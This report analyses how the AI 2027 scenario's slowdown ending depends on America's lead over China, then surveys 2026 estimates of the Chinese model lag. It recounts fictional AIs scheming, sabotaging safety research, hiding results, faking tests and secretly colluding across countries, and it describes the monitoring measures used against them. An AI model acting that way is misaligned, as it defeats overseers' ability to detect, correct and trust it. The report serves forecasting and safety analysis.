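# How the AI 2027 safety slowdown depends on the size of America's lead over China

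## The AI 2027 scenario and what a lead means in it

AI 2027 is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story. It follows a fictional American company month by month from mid-2025 until it builds superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits in October 2027, when the company has reason to suspect that its most capable AI is working against it and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In the race ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to a weaker system that its staff can monitor and fixes the problem, and people stay in charge.

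When the committee votes on whether to slow down, the company's Chinese rival is two months behind, so the company appears to have only two months for safety work before it loses first place. The size of the lead therefore affects whether the better ending could happen at all. How the lead is measured also matters, because "lead" can refer to several quantities that may not change together.

### Authorship and status

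Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit that forecasts AI development. According to the project's *About Us* page, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, specialised in forecasting chip production. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote their material to make it more readable.

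In a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026), Lifland dated the first draft to early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. About 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people shaped the text. The exercises are four-hour games in which eight to fourteen people play out the arrival of advanced AI. They start in April 2027, just after China has stolen an American AI. The AI Futures Project chose that date because it is the last point in the story that its staff feel is anywhere close to a robust prediction. The October vote and the two-month lead central to the argument before it both come after that date.

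The writers present all this as prediction, and Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that they hope these events will not happen. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then looked for the most likely route from the same starting point to a future in which humans keep control. They think slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but they do not endorse many other decisions in either branch. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months proved too short to make the AI safe, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions that made such an ending realistic. He also agreed with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier in the published version than it should.

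The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for the key breakthroughs, but their median estimates were later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team lengthened its forecasts after publication and then shortened them. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress on the team, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This means an AI that a company would rather use on its own than employ the best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect that milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main new evidence is an estimate by METR, a research nonprofit, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in previous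 years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate.

### The story up to the vote

The leading AI company in AI 2027 is the fictional OpenBrain. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent, also fictional. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research, so that each model helps produce the next one sooner. By early 2026, a model named Agent-1 is helping OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than its human researchers could alone.

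The scenario tracks this effect with the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The figure includes the time that experiments take to run, so it measures the pace of the whole research process. It covers only progress in algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into performance. AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms and the other half to increases in computing power, or compute, which keeps growing at its normal rate. It therefore estimates that a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times as fast.

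China is short of compute. In mid-2026 it holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, made up of smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government responds by pooling its AI companies' research and sending most new chips to one enormous site. It also plans to steal a model's weights, a very large file of learned numbers. Anyone who copies the file has the model. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence uses an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights in fragments from about 25 servers. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and DeepCent uses the stolen model for its own research.

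Meanwhile, Agent-2 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress three times as fast in January, a multiplier of 3. In March comes Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding is just one of the things that limit research, but it reaches 10 in June and 25 in August. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any person, and a multiplier of 50. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10. By then its last spy has been caught, so it must now train its own models.

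One of the breakthroughs behind Agent-3 makes its reasoning harder to monitor. Earlier models reasoned in a chain of thought, written in ordinary language that researchers could read. Agent-3 instead passes large bundles of numbers back into itself. These may carry over a thousand times more information than a word of text, but nobody can read them directly. According to AI 2027, much of the story depends on this guess. If the AIs that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, it says, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily and the whole story becomes more hopeful.

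An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers tried to instil. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cannot set its models' goals directly. It writes down the principles it wants, trains its models on them and watches how they behave, but a model with other goals might also behave well under observation. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions the training process cannot distinguish an honest answer from a convincing one. As a result, the models gradually become misaligned. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is honest only about things the training process can verify, though it does not plot against the company. Agent-4 does plot against it, and aims to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The writers are unsure of the details, and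 Lifland recalled giving the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

OpenBrain's safety researchers find clues, but no proof, that Agent-4 is scheming. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that the unaltered model had been sabotaging it. Probes that read the model's internal activity often register deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Sceptics in the company reply that the probes are prone to false alarms and that Agent-4 could do little harm inside a monitored data centre. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch scheming of this kind. In that case there would be no vote on whether to slow down, and even a large lead would not help.

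In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The public is angry, and the White House puts government officials on a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's executives. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents stress that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training, closer monitoring and almost full speed. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the people who decide stand to lose a lot of power if they slow their research.

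### Calendar time, capability and compute

"Two months behind" refers to calendar time: DeepCent's best AI in August 2027 is roughly where OpenBrain's was in June. The multipliers are consistent with this, since DeepCent's is 10 in August and OpenBrain's had reached 10 two months earlier. Calendar time is the simplest way to measure a lead, but it still requires deciding which systems to compare. DeepSeek, a real Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably had a similarly capable model internally for some time. The problem is worse in the scenario, where OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself.

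A lead in capability is the gap between what the two AIs can do. One way to express it is in months of ordinary, human-only research. At a multiplier of 25, each calendar month yields 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, so two calendar months yield 2 × 25 = 50 months, a little over four years. The same calculation for other dates in the story shows how much a lead in calendar time can differ from a lead in capability.

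| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | Ordinary algorithmic progress within the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | about 1.5 | about 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | up to 50 months |
| September 2027 | 2 months | 50 | up to 100 months |

In AI 2027, America's lead over China shrinks by two thirds in calendar time between mid-2026 and August 2027, but grows about fivefold in capability. Someone who looks only at the calendar will therefore conclude that China is catching up, even though its systems are falling further behind.

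These figures are rough, and they lean high. The multiplier was still rising during the two months. If it climbed steadily from 10 in June to 25 in August, the lag equals about 35 months of ordinary progress. Counting compute as well as algorithms also lowers the result. If half of progress runs at 25 times the normal speed and half at the normal speed, the overall rate is 13 times normal, and two months equal 26 months of ordinary progress. The multiplier also measures only the speed of progress, not how much more is possible. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a hundredfold multiplier that halves the cost of training a given model five to ten times within weeks, and then runs into physical limits. A leader near such a ceiling gains little from further months, while a follower can still close most of the gap. OpenBrain is approaching a milder version of this in September, when it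 is about to exhaust what Agent-4's basic design can do.

The multipliers are estimates from the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement that relies partly on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The *Takeoff Forecast* also describes it as plausible that the 2027 progress from AIs that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AIs that surpass humans at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than depicted. If progress were slower, a two-month lead would mean a much smaller gap in capability.

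The two-month lead measures how long ago OpenBrain was where DeepCent is now. How long OpenBrain could pause without losing its lead depends on how long DeepCent would need to catch up at its own pace. If DeepCent's multiplier stayed at 10, it would need five months to make 50 months of ordinary progress. Better AIs would raise that multiplier along the way and shorten the time needed, and another theft could let DeepCent catch up overnight.

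DeepCent's pace depends largely on its compute share, the fraction of the world's AI-relevant computing power that it can use. In August 2027 DeepCent has 10%, OpenBrain 20% and all American companies together 70%. AI 2027 attributes most of the difference in speed to this deficit, since even a vast workforce of AI researchers has to wait for chips to run its experiments on. A lead in compute can change separately from a lead in time. The theft of Agent-2 gave DeepCent, within hours, a model that OpenBrain was still improving, but OpenBrain kept its twofold advantage in compute. In August the White House draws up a plan to take the data centres of other American companies under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, five times DeepCent's, without lengthening its lead in time. In the slowdown ending,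 this compute advantage allows the slowdown to succeed after the two-month lead is used up.

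## The ending as written: a two-month lead spent and regained

OpenBrain's two-month lead lasts until December 2027, about two months after the committee votes to slow down. The company has no AI it can trust until January 2028. It moves slightly ahead of DeepCent in February and builds a superintelligence in April. In July that AI makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that leaves the United States in charge. The lead gives OpenBrain time to go back to a weaker model. Its recovery comes mostly from compute, with help from sabotage, safety research that succeeds very quickly and DeepCent's failure to control its own AI.

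The AI Futures Project gives the following figures for the two developers.

| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Share of world compute (OpenBrain / DeepCent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 1.5 | not given | not given / just under 6% |
| February 2027, theft of Agent-2 | same model at first | about 3 | not given | about 2 to 1 |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 | 20% / 10% |
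| October 2027, at the vote | 2 months | 70 | not given | 20% / 10% |
| November 2027, Safer-1 and the merger | shrinking | 20 | not given | 50% / 10% |
| December 2027 | none | not given | not given | 50% / 10% |
| January 2028, Safer-2 | not given | about 70 | not given | 50% / 10% |
| February 2028, Safer-3 | small | 200 | 150 | 50% / 10% |
| April 2028, Safer-4 | small | not given | not given | 50% / 10% |

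The theft of Agent-2 erases DeepCent's lag of about six months, although its engineers need about a month to run the stolen model efficiently on China's mixed and generally poorer chips. By August, before the vote, DeepCent is two months behind again. It moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the compute. OpenBrain's lead therefore comes partly from its chips and would probably have kept growing, as it does in the race ending, where it reaches three months in November.

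### Spending the two months

The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of heavy public pressure and its members' own fears about Agent-4. In the race ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to carry on, so two members' votes decide which ending occurs.

Before switching Agent-4 off, OpenBrain locks the memory that its half a million copies share, which forces them to write to each other in English on Slack, an office messaging service. Weaker models are fast enough to read all the messages. The copies still have old lies to keep up, and they can no longer easily agree on a story. The safety team collects the lies and uses them to train a new lie detector. AI companies had ignored earlier detectors because they raised too many false alarms. OpenBrain had only about ten people with a year or more of experience in aligning superhuman AI, so it also brings in several dozen outside researchers,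 which increases its expertise about fivefold.

The researchers then question Agent-4 about its own work. They isolate saved versions of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each one the same questions. Every version claims that its methods for reading the inside of a neural network are too complicated for people to understand. When pressed for details, the versions contradict each other. The researchers learn that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret such networks and has hidden its results so that it could use them to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. This finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

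Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is weaker but has to reason in English. Engineers start from the early training of Agent-2 and leave out the channel that let Agent-3 and Agent-4 pass unreadable numbers back into themselves. OpenBrain does not reward Safer-1 for reasoning that looks nice, since this could teach it to hide its real reasoning. Other software rewords its text to break up any coded messages. On large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards largely the same behaviour as Agent-4's did, but people can generally follow its reasoning and would notice any substantial plotting.

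According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because research now moves too fast for unassisted people to keep up. This is risky because the company suspects Agent-4 of sabotage and intends Safer-1 to replace it.

The change also cuts OpenBrain's research multiplier from 70 with Agent-4 to barely 20 with Safer-1. OpenBrain had first passed 20 between June 2027, when its multiplier was 10, and August, when it was 25, so by this measure it goes back about two and a half months. It then needs until January to build a readable model as capable as the Agent-4 of October, a total delay of about three months. Both estimates exceed OpenBrain's two-month lead.

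DeepCent catches up only in December because it progresses slowly. In August it is where OpenBrain was in June, and at half of OpenBrain's speed it needs about four months to make the progress OpenBrain made between June and August. That would give it a multiplier of roughly 25 in December, when Safer-1 has been improving from 20 for several weeks. These rough calculations are consistent with the tie in the story. They also suggest that OpenBrain's compute advantage was already lengthening its lead before the merger.

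### Buying the lead back with compute

In November OpenBrain's leaders can see that their lead is shrinking. The President negotiates with the other American AI companies, then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the top five and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant compute rises from 20% to 50%. Another 20% is in the United States, but it sits in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure. DeepCent stays at 10%, so OpenBrain's compute advantage grows from twofold to fivefold in about a month.

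This works only because the losing companies cooperate. Their leaders accept token payments for their chips and do not sue. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resist, which could easily last longer than the two-month lead.

The merger also gives five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, control of half of the world's AI compute. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world, for instance by giving the AIs a secret loyalty to a small group. None of them tries, because they worry that their allies or the AIs might betray them. Such a loyalty would also be hard to hide in a model that reasons in English, and every committee member can read the records of the others' conversations with the AIs.

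By December the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable. In the past, human researchers with good ideas could make up for a shortage of chips, and AI 2027 cites DeepSeek's V3 model as an example. Now AIs do all the AI research in both countries, so AI 2027 predicts that the country with more compute will pull ahead. The American government tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware that, among other things, tracks their location.

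Chinese leaders fear that they will fall behind for good. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if they cannot get an agreement. They have already been preparing to invade Taiwan, whose chip maker TSMC was still supplying more than 80% of American AI chips in August. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to appear to give in or believes that inspections could guarantee the other's honesty. OpenBrain's recovery therefore depends on China not going to war during these months.

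In February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, and DeepCent-1, the Chinese model, has 150. OpenBrain is ahead again, but only by days or weeks. Its multiplier was about 70 in January. If that grew to 200 over one month, OpenBrain passed 150 about eight days before reaching 200 assuming a constant daily percentage increase, or about twelve days before assuming a constant daily amount. Even if the January and February figures were almost two months apart, DeepCent would be only about two or three weeks behind.

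The lead looks larger when measured in capability. At roughly 175 times the normal speed, eight days produce nearly four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, about as much as the two-month lead represented in August 2027. The comparison is approximate because the multipliers are rough estimates. OpenBrain thus regains its lead in capability, but it no longer has a comparable amount of calendar time to spend on safety.

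In a later blog post, the AI Futures Project wrote that China lags by three to six months through 2028 in the scenario and never fully closes the gap. In the slowdown ending, however, the lag is two months in August 2027, zero in December and probably a few weeks at most in February. The post is closer to the race ending, where DeepCent is three months behind in November. The post also gives the leading American company 15–20% of the world's compute and assumes that the United States barely pools its chips, which matches the story before the merger. Readers of the post would think that OpenBrain had months to spare throughout, but in the slowdown ending it has almost none when it decides whether to trust a superintelligence.

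### Slowing DeepCent by sabotage

OpenBrain also gains ground because the United States attacks DeepCent's computers. In December, cyberattacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%. Much of the slowdown comes from precautions, such as testing each dataset many times for planted harmful data. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain too, but less. OpenBrain has more compute, while DeepCent runs everything from a single enormous site and has to guard against one failure stopping all its work.

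By February the Americans are slowing DeepCent by 40%. They can now use hundreds of thousands of AI agents to plan and carry out attacks. The site is very well protected, so the most promising targets are outside it: the supply of chips and electricity, and the few people who work there.

Kokotajlo and Lifland do not specify whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes this 40% slowdown. If it does, DeepCent would have reached 150 ÷ 0.6 = 250 without the sabotage, well above OpenBrain's 200. If it does not, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 150 × 0.6 = 90, which would make OpenBrain more than twice as fast as DeepCent instead of a third faster. Ending attacks by both countries would also speed up OpenBrain, though by less. Without sabotage, compute may therefore not have been enough to restore the lead.

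An effect of 40% is also a favourable assumption. American cyberattacks did little damage in February 2027, even though DeepCent had moved only part of its compute to the protected site. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a theoretical paper that they read as predicting that better AI will eventually favour defenders in cyberwarfare. In the story, though, American attacks become more effective between December and February. The writers attribute this to America's growing lead in capability, which the sabotage helps to widen.

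### Aligning an AI in three months

Extra compute alone would have given OpenBrain a more powerful misaligned AI. OpenBrain also has to learn how to train a model that really adopts the company's written principles, which takes about three months.

Hundreds of alignment researchers join the project around December and use Safer-1 as their test subject. They try one training method after another, reading the resulting model's reasoning and comparing its goals with the ones they intended. Because they can read the reasoning, they can see where a method has failed, which they could not tell from the model's behaviour alone, and quickly try another. In January they produce Safer-2, which is aligned, still has readable reasoning and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

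In an appendix, the AI Futures Project lists techniques that might make up the new training method. Researchers could limit what the model knows about its situation during parts of its training, making it harder for the model to fake good behaviour. They could have AIs debate each other, so that dishonest claims are more likely to be exposed. They could also devote perhaps 40% of the compute budget to alignment training, up from 1%. The project describes the list as incomplete and does not show that the combination would work on a model as capable as Safer-2.

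AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. The three-month schedule is therefore plausible only if Safer-1, which is misaligned, does useful safety research while people read its reasoning. Human researchers still have to read the reports and argue over them, because they do not fully trust the AIs. Three months would be far too short if this turned out to be the slowest part, or if Safer-1's reasoning were less faithful than it looked.

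People soon lose the ability to check the models for themselves. Safer-3 uses a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and Safer-2 can follow its reasoning but people cannot. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, and each new model depends on an older one to confirm it is safe. An unnoticed mistake in Safer-2 could therefore affect every later model.

In February, Safer-3 also advises the President on three possible strategies. The United States could hold its AIs back and let China overtake it, race hard until it can defeat China, or make a deal that gives each country most of what it wants. Safer-3 is still unsure whether people could lose control of its successors, and thinks it could reduce this risk if it had more freedom to proceed cautiously. The President chooses to race. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of robot factories, and much of the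 early output goes to the military.

Safer-4 arrives in April and is vastly better than the best people in every field. Almost a million AI researchers are at work, each thinking at 40 times human speed. AIs wrote most of the tests Safer-4 passes and most of the case for trusting it. The alignment team knows it has only one chance, because if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late. Some people beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

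In October the same argument about DeepCent lost by two votes. By April OpenBrain has five times the compute and a much better understanding of alignment, but its lead is probably a few weeks at most. It never uses the regained lead for safety work. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but the team could not have known this when OpenBrain went ahead.

### DeepCent's AI sells out China

In January 2028, DeepCent faces the same safety problem from a weaker position. It knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that DeepCent-1 is misaligned in a similar way. It was level with OpenBrain a month earlier, but it has only a fifth of OpenBrain's compute and could not expect to catch up again after a pause. So it looks for a safety method that is quick to apply and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one. DeepCent has even less expertise in alignment than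 OpenBrain had in August. The Chinese government orders it to use a method that everyone present finds convincing, but the method fails.

By June, DeepCent's next model, DeepCent-2, is advising the Chinese government and has a role in its military. American diplomats warn that the model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They do agree to tests that Safer-4 has designed, and have older Chinese models build and run them. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it effectively controls security in China's data centres, but they make no further progress.

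In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs bargain according to their relative power. Safer-4 gets the rights to most resources in space and can do almost anything it wants on Earth. DeepCent-2 gets the remaining resources, including a few extra percent in return for agreeing to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with one under American control.

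Neither AI trusts the other, so to enforce the deal they agree to design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the terms, and chips that can run only that AI. The United States and China then replace their old chips at the same rate. A country can hide some old chips, but once most chips in both countries run Consensus-1, anyone who wants to break the agreement has to fight their own infrastructure first. Chinese leaders believe they have signed an ordinary peace treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House. Around 2030 the Chinese government tries to suppress pro-democracy protests, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort, and a bloodless coup follows, then elections.

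OpenBrain's small lead and larger compute share give Safer-4 a stronger bargaining position than DeepCent-2. But DeepCent-2 is willing to betray China because DeepCent failed to align it and because of the particular goals it happened to acquire, not because of OpenBrain's advantage. It wants resources and interesting research problems, cares little about Earth and prefers a deal to a war. An AI that wanted Earth for itself might have fought, while one loyal to the Chinese government might still have accepted a treaty but would have negotiated for China. Even in this better ending, the misaligned DeepCent-2 keeps a share of the resources in space.

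### The writers' caveats

The AI Futures Project does not recommend this ending as a plan. It acknowledges that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describes it as a best guess at how people might muddle through. Muddling through would take luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, intense safety work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Kokotajlo and Lifland say this ending was harder to write than the race ending because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position.

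The AI 2027 team published the slowdown ending partly to draw criticism from more optimistic people. They think many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and they would like the companies to write their own scenarios in similar detail. From private conversations, they have the impression that most people working at the leading AI companies do not expect to need a slowdown at all.

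*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, praises the scenario overall but considers only the race ending realistic. It finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. The scenario's writers partly concede this when they call their assumptions about alignment optimistic.

In the same appendices, the writers promised policy recommendations quite different from either ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen on a plan that calls for an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". In the slowdown ending, by contrast, OpenBrain takes about six months to get from the vote to Safer-4.

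## How far behind Chinese developers were in 2026

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The lowest was about two months. Researchers generally take a Chinese model and work out how long ago an American model was equally good. They use different tests, compare different groups of models and date the models differently, so two estimates for the same model can be months apart.

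### The newest estimates

The two-month figure comes from Sebastian Raschka, a language-model researcher who tracks open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many leading Chinese developers release their models this way, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the earliest public closed model that scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and counts the days between the two releases. Artificial Analysis often revises its index, so he uses an early version throughout. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a news summary in Japanese, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out. Other major open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind.

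By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight developer had released a better model since. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337. The measured lag is smallest on the day the follower releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release.

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much weaker on Artificial Analysis' current index. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave its score as 47, which is 28% below Fable 5.2's 65. The gap was 8% on the older version Raschka used. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware also reported a projection that the Chinese lag, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine as the United States restricts access to chips and to its companies' models.

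In October, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a more specialised measurement, comparing models on cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

### Government tests and Epoch's index

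The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the longest lag for a 2026 model. In April it tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). CAISI's method, which was developed for exams, treats each model as a student and each task as a question. It assumes that the chance of success is p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a curve that converts the difference into a probability. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to give each model a single ability score.

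DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It did worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out. One was PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. But on a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro was only one point behind Opus 4.6. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them after seeing V4 Pro's scores.

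Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Outside cyber, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of each other on every benchmark in the assessment, so small differences in ability can evidently move the estimated lag by months. China therefore did not necessarily catch up by two months between April and June.

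CAISI may also have made assessments that it did not publish. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Congressman Ro Khanna asked about press reports that CAISI had been unable to release some of its work. He also cited reports that the White House had abruptly removed two of CAISI's leaders (Khanna, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the model was closest to Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tests, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. On longer exercises, in which a model has to work its way through a simulated computer network, AISI found it level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of about seven months. The seven-month figure is probably more relevant to AI 2027, since automated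 AI research also consists of long tasks in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, briefly seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the part of a website or app that users see. The result came from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

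A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would see a smaller difference.

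Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI also reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January.

| Estimate | What it compares | Measure | Lag |
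|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of a general index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | General ability; cyber tasks | About 6 months; about 4 months |
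| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | General index | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, all models since 2023 | Chinese and American models | General index | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The gap looks smallest when it is measured by users' votes. Stanford University's AI Index reported that the best American model had an Arena rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Most people ask chatbots for things that several models can do well, and in those cases their votes depend partly on style. CAISI's scale is based on the odds of solving a task instead. On both scales, a 400-point difference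 means a tenfold difference in the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

Some news reports express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. These figures suggest that the scores are converging, but converting them into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. A percentage of an Arena rating means even less because the scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing any votes.

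Public benchmarks also make Chinese models look better than they are. Developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, or concentrate on the skills that well-known tests measure. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers sometimes rent an open model from an outside company, which may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own scores.

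Epoch AI's average lag is four months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones, probably because the averages cover different periods. The seven-month average goes back to 2023 and includes gaps of up to 14 months, while the four-month average begins in January 2026. The two groups also differ because some open-weight models are American. Raschka's list includes Meta's Llama 3.1 and Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind at release. This does not explain the difference between the averages, though, because when the best open-weight model is Chinese, China cannot be further behind than that model on the same test.

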